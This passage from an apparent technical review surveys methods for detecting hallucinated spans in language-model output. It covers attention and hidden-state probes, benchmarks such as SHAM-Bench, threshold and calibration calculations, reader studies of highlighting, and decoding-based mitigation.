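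- the average attention it receives from later tokens, corrected for its position
- how evenly that attention is spread over the later tokens
- how evenly the token's own attention is spread over earlier ones.

The last two are entropies divided by their maximum, so they range from 0, when all the attention involves one token, to 1, when it is spread evenly. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so three numbers per head give 3,072 per token. A small Transformer takes these numbers as input, and a conditional random field (CRF) assigns the labels. The CRF scores the sequence of labels as a whole, which helps keep the words of one span together.

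On RAGTruth, the best versions reached an F1 of 56.3 on question answering, 55.3 on data-to-text and 44.5 on summaries. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B to list the spans gave 59.7, 50.4 and 41.6. The encoder tagger LettuceDetect-large does better on the first two tasks and about equally well on summaries, though its scores may use a different unit. Still, there is little sign that detectors using attention patterns beat those that read the text when evidence is available.

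How well the method detects each type of hallucination also depends on the task. With unmodified attention weights, it found 65% of the tokens in evident conflicts in data-to-text. In question answering, it found only 4% of those tokens, but 74% of the tokens in evident baseless additions.

Ogasa and Arase ran finished answers from other models through Llama-3-8B and recorded its attention weights. Their detector therefore works on text from closed models, but its signals come from Llama-3-8B processing the answer rather than from the model that wrote it.

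### Training a probe to find invented entities

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, as a model writes them. They chose entities because these have clear boundaries in the text, unlike atomic claims.

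Obeso and colleagues first needed long answers with many specific details that could be wrong. Answers to the 2,280 prompts in an existing set, LongFact, were often vague, so the team built LongFact++, which is about ten times larger. Most of its prompts come from 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, with 20 questions on each. The rest ask for biographies, research summaries with references, and the facts of landmark court cases. The legal prompts use famous cases because models often declined to answer about obscure ones, and a refusal contains no entities to label.

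Claude 4 Sonnet then labelled the answers using web search. It copied out each entity, searched for evidence, and labelled the entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two labels counted as hallucinated. A program discarded any entity that didn't appear word for word in the answer, since the labelling model sometimes quoted text that wasn't there.

A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. For a larger test, Obeso and colleagues had a model reword Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors. The labelling process found 729 (80.6%) of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. All the errors it missed were details it had not extracted to label.

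The false flags may be the bigger problem. If a fifth of the entities in ordinary answers are wrong, then at these rates about 44% of the entities labelled as hallucinated would be correct. The real share depends on how often the models err. A probe trained on such labels could partly learn to flag facts that are hard to find online.

### How the probe works

The simplest version is a linear probe. It takes the hidden state hᵢ of token i from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and computes

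pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where w and b are learned and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model itself doesn't change, and the extra computation is negligible.

Training has to allow for labels that cover too much. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, and it makes little sense to punish the probe for a low score on "born". The loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

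BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its label y. The first sum covers all tokens, and entity tokens get a weight wᵢ of 10 because other tokens greatly outnumber them. The second sum covers entities s and includes only the highest-scoring token in each. ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from every token and later needs only one high score per invented entity.

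A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights inside the model's layers, which can change what the model writes. Without a safeguard, they reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. A penalty for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities raised accuracy to 71.2% and lowered the detector's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

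### Results against probability and sampling methods

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy is a sampling method that generates ten alternatives and measures how much their meanings differ.

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench (medical) | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
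| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long answers, including medical ones that were absent from training. It can disappear on short answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, plain entropy reached 0.94 on TriviaQA and the linear probe reached 0.92. The MATH result is surprising because wrong solutions often contain no invented entity, and it suggests that the probes learned to detect more than invented entities.

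Obeso and colleagues also tested whether probes could be trained on cheaper labels from short trivia answers alone. On long answers, these probes scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers lost less when tested on short ones, scoring under 0.05 below probes trained on short answers. Labelling long answers therefore seems worth the expense.

With an AUROC of 0.90, the LoRA probe still makes many mistakes. On LongFact, it finds 72% of the hallucinated entities when allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the others. In an answer with 100 entities, ten of them hallucinated, it would catch about seven and wrongly flag nine correct ones. The entity labels in this test also came from Claude, so some of the apparent mistakes may be labeling errors.

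In another experiment, Llama-3.3-70B's answer was cut off and replaced with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from about 55% to 9%, but the share answered correctly also fell, from 21% to 10%. This trade-off might suit a medical reference tool, but few people would accept it in a general assistant.

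The probes are not designed to reliably detect false relationships between real things. For example, "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" can be wrong even though the academy and the year both exist. The labelling model sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but not consistently.

### Predicting disagreement without sampling

Labels for a probe can come from web search or from inconsistency among the model's own answers. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 20 extra answers to each training question and used a language model to compare them with every claim in the original answer. A claim's uncertainty is the fraction of samples that contradict it, excluding those that don't mention it. If 12 samples support "opened in 2012", four contradict it and four don't mention it, the uncertainty is 4/16, or 0.25.

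The probe learns to predict this number from a single run. It has about 25 million parameters and reads hidden states from three layers in the middle of the model. Each of its 32 slots can output one span, with a start, an end and an uncertainty score, or stay empty. Because the slots are separate, spans can overlap, which a tagger with one label per token can't represent.

Across five models, SpanUQ's AUROC ranged from 0.908 to 0.944. These figures measure how well it predicts disagreement between samples, not how well it detects false claims. Zhang and colleagues compared it with sampling methods that give every span in an answer the same score, which puts those methods at a disadvantage.

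A test against human judgement is more informative. Annotators judged 2,000 spans from Qwen3-14B and found 18.6% of them wrong. After removing the fifth that SpanUQ scored as most uncertain, 10.5% of the remaining spans were wrong. The removed fifth therefore contained a little over half of all the errors, but about half of its spans were correct. SpanUQ's scores are useful for deciding which claims to check first, but too imprecise for deleting text automatically.

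### Comparing runs with and without the documents

When an answer is supposed to rely on retrieved documents, a detector can measure how much those documents affect each word. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, run the same finished answer through an open model twice, once with the documents in the input and once without them. For each answer token, they subtract one hidden state from the other:

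Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents)

The documents should have a clearer effect on supported words than on invented ones. But a later sentence may rely on a fact the answer has already taken from the documents, so its own tokens change little. To account for this, CORTEX computes a second feature by subtracting the attention-weighted average change in the preceding answer tokens. A small classifier takes both features as input.

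A final step smooths the scores, on the assumption that neighbouring tokens usually have the same label. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, with Qwen3-8B as the reader, the first feature alone reached an average precision (a summary of the precision-recall curve) of 0.473. Adding the second raised it to 0.534, and smoothing raised it to 0.594. The best competing method reached 0.458, but the comparison did not include an encoder tagger.

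The smoothing is strong, with an assumed probability of 0.993 that the next token has the same label. A lone suspicious token in the middle of well-supported text therefore needs a raw score above 0.9999 for its smoothed score to exceed 0.5, and a single wrong year could easily fall below that threshold. It might still rank above other tokens, and average precision measures only ranking, but a tool that highlights text would need a different setting.

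In the same test, token likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while Obeso and colleagues report 0.71 for perplexity on long answers. Much of the gap probably comes from the first-token effect. Obeso and colleagues score an entity by its highest-scoring token, so one uncertain token is enough to flag it, while Furumai and colleagues count every hallucinated token. Furumai and colleagues also take the likelihoods from a model that didn't write the answers.

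### Finding where a span begins

Gupta and Buscaldi trained classifiers on hidden states to tag each token as begin, inside or outside. The table shows the best F1 among five classifiers. The last column shows the score a detector would get on inside tokens by tagging every token "inside".

| Model that wrote the answers | Beginnings among test tokens | F1, beginning | F1, inside | F1, everything tagged "inside" |
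|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (1.7B) | 265 of 10,985 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 707 of 32,017 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Mistral (7B) | 57 of 11,914 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Inside tokens score much higher partly because they are common, especially for TinyLlama, where 57% of test tokens are inside a hallucinated span and tagging every token as inside already scores 0.73. Beginnings give the clearer signal, as the RAGTruth probabilities suggested. For SmolLM2, where AUROC is available, the simplest classifier reached 0.90 on beginnings and 0.72 on inside tokens. Precision on beginnings is still low because they are rare.

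Adding a CRF, which rules out an inside tag without a beginning before it, made tagging more selective. On SmolLM2, it raised one classifier's precision on beginnings from 0.29 to 0.42 but lowered recall from 0.40 to 0.24. Using different layers had a larger effect on F1. Gupta and Buscaldi had selected the layers where average hidden states differed most between correct and hallucinated text, but one random selection raised the best F1 on beginnings from 0.35 to 0.44. Their selection rule seems to add little, and this kind of probe can probably score above 0.35.

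They also had other models read the answers. Using Gemma 2 (2B) to read SmolLM2's answers raised F1 for detecting the beginnings of hallucinations from 0.35 to 0.48. Because Gemma 2 is the more capable model, they also tested a weaker reader by having the small SmolLM2 read Mistral's answers. With the best classifier for each, SmolLM2's hidden states gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.242, compared with 0.221 for Mistral's own. With the simplest classifier, Mistral's states did better, at 0.172 compared with 0.130. The test has only 57 beginnings and each classifier was trained once, so these results suggest only that SmolLM2's hidden states worked about as well as Mistral's own.

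### Do models "know" when they hallucinate?

Gupta and Buscaldi's results give little sign that a probe works much better on the hidden states of the model that wrote the text than on another model's. A larger experiment by Obeso and colleagues points the same way. They trained LoRA probes on five models and tested each on text from the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text. People often take the success of probes as evidence that a model knows when it is making something up, but these experiments give little evidence that such knowledge is limited to the model that wrote the text.

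Probes on larger models did better whichever model had written the text, and every probe did better on text from smaller models. This fits a simpler explanation, that probes draw on what the reading model has learned about the world. Larger models have learned more facts, and smaller models' mistakes are easier to recognise. Probes may also pick up features of the text itself, such as very precise details about an obscure subject.

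The generating model may still have a signal that other models lack. High entropy at the first wrong token is evidence that the model was uncertain when it wrote that token, and two models trained on similar text may be uncertain about the same facts. But a probe's success shows only that hidden states help predict which words are wrong, not that the model had the right answer available or can report its mistake. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether sentences in their own long answers contained hallucinations, AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68. Fine-tuning the models to answer that question helped only slightly.

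### Practical limits

Probes and attention features need a model whose weights are open. A team can run a closed model's answers through an open model, which takes an extra pass. Token probabilities are easier to get, because some commercial services supply them with the answer.

A probe also has to be trained for each model. Hidden states differ in size and meaning between models, so Zhang and colleagues trained a separate probe and chose new layers for each of their five models. The labels are easier to reuse. In one test by Obeso and colleagues, a probe on Mistral-Small-24B performed almost as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers as when trained on Mistral's own. A team that changes models can therefore keep its labelled data and retrain only the probe. If the probe instead runs on a fixed open model that processes another model's text, the team may not need to retrain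 it when the generating model changes, although it should test the detector on the new model's text.

Confident errors are the hardest to catch. If a model has firmly learned a wrong date, the date gets a high probability and appears in every sample. Token probabilities will miss it, and SpanUQ's training labels will mark it as certain. Labels from web search don't have this flaw, so a probe like that of Obeso and colleagues could in principle learn to flag such errors. Their TriviaQA results are mildly encouraging, because all the wrong answers there came from questions the model got wrong in all five attempts. But those five answers may have differed, so the errors weren't necessarily confident ones. The reading model may also have learned the same false date as the generating model, in which case only outside evidence can expose the error.

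## Testing a detector on new kinds of text and setting its threshold

A detector's published score measures how well it works on answers written by particular models and labelled by particular people. A team's own answers will differ in some of these ways. A difference between a detector's training text and the text it checks is called distribution shift, and it can halve the detector's score.

### SHAM-Bench

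Huang and Lane released SHAM-Bench in October 2026 to measure this problem. It combines 6,461 answers with human span labels from six datasets. The answers are divided into nine test sets, three of which come from RAGTruth. The six tasks are answering questions with supplied evidence, answering questions without it, describing structured records, writing biographies, summarising and translating. Some datasets supplied no evidence, so Huang and Lane used GPT-5 to retrieve it.

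Huang and Lane tested seven detectors, two of which judge only whole sentences. The table gives span-F1, averaged over answers, for the other five. The first two score columns are means over test sets, calculated from their results. The last column is their overall score, the mean over the six tasks, with the standard deviation between tasks in brackets.

| Detector | Three RAGTruth sets | Six other sets | Overall |
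|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.518 (0.19) |
| LettuceDetect-large, trained on RAGTruth | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.482 (0.21) |
| FAVA (7B), trained on planted errors | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.381 (0.15) |
| Encoder tagger, trained on PsiloQA | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.239 (0.12) |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted, with reasoning | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.498 (0.07) |

Both detectors trained on RAGTruth score about half as high on the other sets, and the drop occurs even when the task stays the same. Llama-2-13B scores 0.835 on RAGTruth's summaries but 0.323 on FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten language models. FaithBench is probably harder too, since GPT-5-mini also drops, but much less, from 0.541 to 0.387. GPT-5-mini is the steadiest detector across tasks and the best on the six other sets.

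A detector that flags nothing would average about 0.65 in the RAGTruth column, so those averages need careful reading. Training on RAGTruth still gives an advantage. In the pooled scores that Dong and colleagues report, which give no credit for flagging nothing, LettuceDetect-large scores 58.9 on RAGTruth, compared with 44.2 for GPT-5-mini.

However, SHAM-Bench doesn't fully separate the effects of training and prompting, because the trained detectors are small encoders or Llama 2 models from 2023, while GPT-5-mini is a much newer general model. GPT-5-mini may also have benefited from evidence that a model of the same family retrieved.

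FAVA scores only 0.235 on FAVABench, one of the six datasets, even though the same developers made both. They trained FAVA on errors planted in Wikipedia-based passages, while FAVABench contains errors that models made on their own. The format of the evidence also matters. AlignScore, one of the two sentence-level detectors, scores 0.290 on descriptions of structured records, compared with 0.699 on summaries. Huang and Lane suspect that its training data included no such records.

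### Detectors reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data

Most answers in RAGTruth's summarisation training data contain few or no hallucinated words. The Llama-2-13B detector trained on RAGTruth marks a similarly small amount of text in every set of summaries, even those that Zhou and colleagues adapted, where 46.6% of the words are hallucinated. The PsiloQA tagger, trained on data in which 96% of examples contain hallucinations, marks far too much text when hallucinations are rare.

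On biographies, the tagger has a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.24. Marking every word would give a precision of 0.23, because 22.7% of the words are hallucinated. On Zhou and colleagues' summaries, its precision is 0.47, again almost exactly the share of hallucinated words, so its marks are hardly better than random ones. It still has the second-best F1 of the five detectors on those summaries. Tests on text with many hallucinations should therefore compare a detector with marking every word as well as with marking none.

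Prompted models can also mark correct text as hallucinated, and reasoning reduces this. Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering raised its overall score from 0.298 to 0.442. Most of the gain came from questions with supplied evidence, where the score rose from 0.176 to 0.647, and from structured records, where it doubled. Hallucinated words are rare in both, and without reasoning the model had been marking correct text. GPT-5-mini gained less, from 0.425 to 0.498. Huang and Lane write that reasoning helps every model on every task, but in their results Qwen3-4B got slightly worse on biographies and translations.

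### What the missed spans were

Huang and Lane also checked which gold spans GPT-5-mini missed. Its marks overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 spans (74.9%), counting overlaps of even a single word. Huang and Lane conclude that many apparent errors are disagreements about boundaries, but the boundaries were often far apart. GPT-5-mini's spans averaged 23 words longer than the gold spans when it marked too much and 31 words shorter when it marked too little.

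Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely:

| Reason for the miss | Share |
|---|---|
| Labelling error: the gold label itself is doubtful | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation: the answer stretches what the evidence supports | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution: a detail assigned to the wrong source or entity | 7% |
| Subjective language, such as "cozy" | 3% |

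If GPT-5.4 is right about the labels, GPT-5-mini truly missed only about 9% of all gold spans. If it is wrong, the figure could be as high as 25%. No person checked GPT-5.4's classifications, and because the two models are closely related, GPT-5.4 may miss the same subtle hallucinations as GPT-5-mini and misclassify them as labelling errors. A team that repeats this analysis should have a person review at least a sample of the supposed labelling errors.

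### Why judges do well on documents and badly on code

SHAM-Bench's results suggest that a prompted judge is the safe choice for unfamiliar text, but the benchmark contains no code, and the judges that Kovács and colleagues tested did badly on code. In SHAM-Bench's tasks, a judge can usually check whether the evidence supports a statement, which general models do reasonably well. The same check gives the wrong result for a bug fix, because even correct new lines aren't in the evidence.

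Both benchmarks also show that a trained detector does best on text like its training data. LettuceDetect-large, which scores higher than GPT-5-mini on RAGTruth, did even worse than the judges on code. Neither a judge nor a detector trained on other material is reliable when the meaning of "supported" changes.

Judges can still do well on some coding tasks. In *Delulu* (2026), a judge gives a single verdict on a short piece of code that fills a gap in a file. The stronger judges accepted at least 89% of the correct completions, and Claude-4.5-Opus missed about 6% of the hallucinated ones. That task is easier than finding a few wrong characters in a long patch. Claude-4.5-Opus may also be a better judge than the open models that Kovács and colleagues tried.

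A detector trained on one dataset can still work on another. Dong and colleagues' SOPO, a 4B reasoning detector, had span-level training only on RAGTruth, but it reached a span-F1 of 73.9 on PsiloQA's English test set. It also scored 89.0 on a benchmark for finding wrong steps in maths solutions, and 75.9 and 69.8 on two benchmarks for verdicts without spans. One possible explanation is that SOPO reasons before it answers, unlike the trained detectors in SHAM-Bench.

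SOPO had the highest average on all four benchmarks, but Dong and colleagues compared it only with models trained from the same starting point, so these tests don't show whether it transfers better than a prompted judge. It led the version trained with CAPO, the method from RL4HS, by 0.6 to 3.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval for that lead included zero on two benchmarks. The maths test may also be unusually easy, because they kept only the 614 of 1,000 solutions on which another model agreed with every label.

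### The same detector at different hallucination rates

Even a detector that works equally well everywhere will have a different precision on each kind of text. Suppose it catches 80% of hallucinated words and wrongly marks 5% of correct ones. In 10,000 words of which 4% are hallucinated, it marks 320 of the 400 hallucinated words and 480 of the 9,600 correct ones. Only 320 of the 800 marked words are hallucinated, so precision is 40%. In general, if h is the share of hallucinated words, r the share of them caught and f the share of correct words marked,

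precision = r · h / (r · h + f · (1 − h))

The rates in this table all occur among SHAM-Bench's test sets.

| Hallucinated words | Example in SHAM-Bench | Precision | Hallucinated share of unmarked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | RAGTruth summaries | 33% | 0.6% |
| 4% | RAGTruth question answering | 40% | 0.9% |
| 14% | Translations | 72% | 3% |
| 23% | Biographies | 83% | 6% |
| 47% | Zhou and colleagues' summaries | 93% | 16% |

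At low hallucination rates, most marks are false alarms, but unmarked text is nearly always fine. At high rates, the marks are reliable, but one unmarked word in six is hallucinated. The highest rate comes from summaries by older systems, so teams using current models should expect rates closer to the top of the table. If a better model cuts the rate from 4% to 2%, the same detector's precision falls from 40% to 25%. Readers may then think the detector has got worse, although only the answers have changed.

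### Labelling a local sample

The local sample should be a random selection of real answers, labelled using the same evidence the detector will receive. A sample of answers chosen because they look suspicious wouldn't show the hallucination rate, though it would save effort. The sample needs to be fairly large because many answers contain no errors. In RAGTruth's question-answering test set, about 18% of answers contain a hallucination. At that rate, 200 answers include about 36 with a hallucination, and an estimate that the detector catches 80% of these has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 500 answers, the margin is about 8 points. Treating each word as a separate observation would make the margin look much smaller than it is, because the words in one span aren't independent.

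Developers can use half of the sample to choose the detector, prompt and threshold, and the other half to measure the result. Tuning on very few examples is risky. Huang and Lane automatically tuned GPT-5-mini's prompt using five examples from each test set. The model's score rose on questions with supplied evidence, fell on those without, and hardly changed overall.

### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Missing a wrong drug dose may be far worse than making a pharmacist check a correct one. If a program deletes marked text automatically, false marks do more harm because they remove correct information.

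If the scores are true probabilities, the best threshold follows from the two costs. Let M be the cost of missing a hallucinated span, F the cost of marking a correct one, and p the probability that a span is hallucinated. Leaving it unmarked has an expected cost of p · M, and marking it costs (1 − p) · F. Marking is the cheaper option when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false mark are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/11, or about 0.09.

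Real detectors' scores are often poor estimates of probability, so it's safer to choose a threshold by counting the mistakes in the local sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sample contains 100 hallucinated spans and the team tries three thresholds. In the last three columns, a false mark has a penalty of 1.

| Threshold | Missed | False marks | Total if a miss costs 1 | If it costs 5 | If it costs 10 |
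|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 150 | 160 | 200 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 160 | 260 |
| 0.8 | 45 | 15 | 60 | 240 | 465 |

The best of the three thresholds is 0.8 if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, 0.5 if a miss is five times as harmful, and 0.3 if it is ten times as harmful. This can't be determined from the F1 score, which doesn't include how harmful each kind of error is.

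### Checking calibration

If a detector is calibrated, about 70% of the spans it scores near 0.7 are hallucinated. The detector in the table above is not calibrated. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 25 misses and removes 45 false marks, so only 25 of the 70 spans with scores in that range (36%) were hallucinated. An interface that showed those scores as percentages would mislead its readers. The fix is to group the spans in the local sample by score and display the hallucinated share of each group instead of the raw score.

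A change in the hallucination rate alone can ruin calibration. If nothing else differs between the training text and the new text, an exact correction is to convert the score to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply by the new odds of hallucination divided by the old ones, and convert the result back to a probability. For a detector calibrated on text with 47% hallucinated words and used on text with 4%, the factor is (0.04/0.96) / (0.47/0.53), or 0.047. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 0.42, so the corrected probability is 0.30. In practice, the kinds of error usually change too, and the correction is only a first guess.

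Detectors that write out their spans often give no usable score. *SpanCalib-VLM*, a system for answers about images, takes candidate spans from a generative model and rescores them with a tagger. The generative model finds more spans, but it is overconfident and the tagger is better calibrated. The system's calibration correlation on English answers was only 0.41, so its scores are still rough.

### Retesting

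A new generating model, document source or prompt can change both the hallucination rate and the kinds of error, so a team should label a fresh sample after any of these changes. Tracking the share of words the detector marks takes less work than labeling, but that share may change little when the hallucination rate does. In the earlier example, halving the hallucination rate from 4% to 2% of words only reduces the share marked from 8.0% to 6.5%. A sudden jump in the share marked is still a good reason to label new answers early.

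### How readers respond to highlighted spans

Accurate highlights are useful only if they help people make better judgements. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 people answered quiz questions about retrieval-based answers in 960 trials. Highlights improved their accuracy. The estimated benefit was largest when the highlights also showed the type of hallucination, and adding explanations didn't increase it. Participants nevertheless ranked the more detailed displays as more useful. In an exploratory test with flipped labels, accuracy was lower when the highlights were unreliable.

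Professional translators showed the reverse pattern, disliking highlights that seemed to help. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in machine translations and asked 24 translators to correct the texts. Those who saw highlights fixed 16 to 20% more of these errors, but most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors, and some found them distracting. Even highlights based on other translators' corrections didn't consistently make translators faster. Highlights also seemed to affect how much people edited. Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while translators into Dutch changed a third less. With only three translators per condition in each language, personal habits may explain some of this.

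Highlights can also make people too suspicious of correct text. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer logic questions and count the contents of jars in photographs. After answering, participants saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. In one condition, colours marked the words GPT-4o had given a low probability. On the logic questions, the colours made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they also seemed to follow correct advice less often. They didn't get significantly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Low probability is a weak sign of error in a logical argument, so highlights from a good detector might work better.

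Readers can also make the opposite mistake and trust text too much because it carries no warning. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one interview participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer. Others read a confidence percentage as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as its agreement with the source. In the paper's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had only a small effect on first impressions, and that effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. These labels applied to whole answers, so the result may not carry over to highlighted spans.

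Highlighting supported text seems riskier than highlighting doubtful text. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight facts taken from the question. The highlights helped people recognise correct answers but also made them more likely to accept wrong ones. Colouring every phrase by how factual it is has a similar risk. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) reports that the colouring increased trust overall, although people who had first rated a flawed answer as accurate trusted it less after seeing the colours. The researchers wrote the scores by hand, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a detector makes mistakes.

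It may help more to tell readers what to check first. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked the doubtful passages in long answers and gave each one some context and a suggested next step. In a test with 18 people who had limited time for checking, this made verification more efficient and less tiring than confidence cues alone. A team can run a similar test with its own readers, and should include errors the detector missed. If people find fewer of those errors with highlights than without, they are treating unmarked text as verified.

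## Choosing a way to reduce hallucination: what recent surveys cover

A detector can locate an error, but the best way to prevent the next one depends on the cause. Suppose a model again answers that the clinic opened in 2012. If its input included the evidence for 2014, the model ignored or misread it, and fetching more documents is unlikely to help. If the input had no such evidence, the model may never have learned the date. A model can also have the right date but reason badly from it, for instance by concluding in 2026 that the clinic has been open for ten years. If no available source gives the date, the model should have answered "I don't know."

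In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) present a framework for banks and similar firms based on diagnosing why a model hallucinates. In their example, a model hallucinates because its training data is out of date. They argue that retraining would be inefficient and that retrieval solves the problem more directly.

### Finding the cause

When an answer is supposed to rely on supplied documents, a person can look for the correct fact in them. For answers from memory, Kim and colleagues propose testing the model by asking the question in about ten wordings, without adding hints.

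- If at least one reply is correct, the original error is a semantic illusion. The term comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know it was Noah.
- If no reply is correct but the model admits uncertainty at least once, the error counts as expressed uncertainty.
- If every reply is confidently wrong, the error is a confabulation, and the model probably lacks the fact or can't reach it.

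Kim and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions without documents. The table breaks down the wrong answers.

| Instructions tried | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Also "If uncertain, say: I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

When the models were allowed to abstain, most confabulations changed to expressed uncertainty, so the models often had some signal that they lacked the answer. But a case gets that label if even one reply among all the variants is unsure, so a user who asks only once may still get a confident error.

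The test for semantic illusions has a similar weakness, because it requires only one correct reply. Gemma answered the median case correctly in only 17% of rewordings, and Llama in 13%. A model that guesses correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, so some of these errors may be due to missing knowledge. Requiring two or three correct replies would make the test stricter.

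Even so, the labels help predict which methods work. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucination. Those that add outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they flagged, while those that change how the model generates or check the answer afterwards corrected almost none. Seven methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged and 3.9% of the confabulations. The 20% figure comes from only three methods and isn't a limit on what good retrieval can do, since the added text may not have contained the missing fact.

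Rewording the question is therefore worth trying before building a retrieval system. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, but most of those hadn't tested whether the error persisted with a different wording or setting.

### Matching the method to the cause

| Cause | Method | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Retrieval | Documents that contain the fact | The search finds the wrong passage, or the model adds details to the right one |
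| One wrong or outdated fact | Model editing (changing the weights that produce it) | Access to the weights, and the correct fact | The change doesn't carry over to related questions, or spreads too far |
| Evidence ignored | Context-aware decoding | The documents, token probabilities and a second run | The model copies errors in the documents |
| Evidence ignored | Correcting flagged spans | The documents and a span detector | The editor changes correct words and leaves missed errors |
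| Knowledge used inconsistently | Self-consistency checks | Extra samples | The model repeats the same error in every sample |
| Knowledge used inconsistently | Contrastive decoding or steering | Access to the model's internal states | The answer becomes less helpful, or the fact was never there |
| Faulty reasoning step | Step-by-step prompting, or a tool such as a calculator | Longer outputs or access to the tool | An early mistake affects every later step |
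| Guess where abstention was right | Refusal tuning, or permission to say "I don't know" | Training access for tuning, only a prompt for permission | The model declines questions it could have answered |

### Step-by-step prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next token. To find the clinic's age, the model can write down 2014 and the current year, then subtract, instead of producing the age directly.

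Step-by-step reasoning adds no facts. If the first step gives the wrong year, correct arithmetic still produces the wrong age, and models often continue from a bad step instead of going back to correct it. The gains also depend on the task and the model. On SHAM-Bench, reasoning helped Qwen3-4B more than GPT-5-mini, but not on biographies or translations.

In a related method, self-reflection, the model reviews its answer and rewrites it if something looks wrong. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, cite a medical experiment in which self-reflection reduced inconsistency from 8.69% to 7.38%. This is a modest gain, and it requires at least one extra pass through the model.

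### Contrastive and context-aware decoding

Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into a chosen token. Contrastive decoding compares two sets of probabilities and favours tokens that gain the most from one to the other. One version compares layers of the same model, on the assumption that early layers favour words that merely sound right and later layers add factual knowledge. It scores each possible token v by

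log p(v at the final layer) − log p(v at an early layer)

Suppose a model that once learned the clinic's date gives "2012" a probability of 0.40 and "2014" a probability of 0.35 at the final layer. Ordinary decoding would probably choose "2012". If the probabilities at the early layer were 0.30 and 0.05, the probability of "2012" has grown by a factor of 1.3 and that of "2014" by a factor of 7, so contrastive decoding chooses "2014". The method has to ignore tokens that are very unlikely at the final layer, because otherwise it would choose a token that rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a factor of 100, over both years.

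Kim and colleagues included ActLCD, a layer-contrasting method, in their re-test. They grouped it with NoVo, which ranks candidate answers using the model's attention heads. This group detected errors well but corrected few of them, and almost no confabulations. The few corrections may be partly due to NoVo's candidate lists, which can contain the right answer.

Context-aware decoding compares runs with and without the documents, much like the CORTEX detector, but uses the difference to choose tokens. Its score is

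(1 + α) · log p(v with documents) − α · log p(v without documents)

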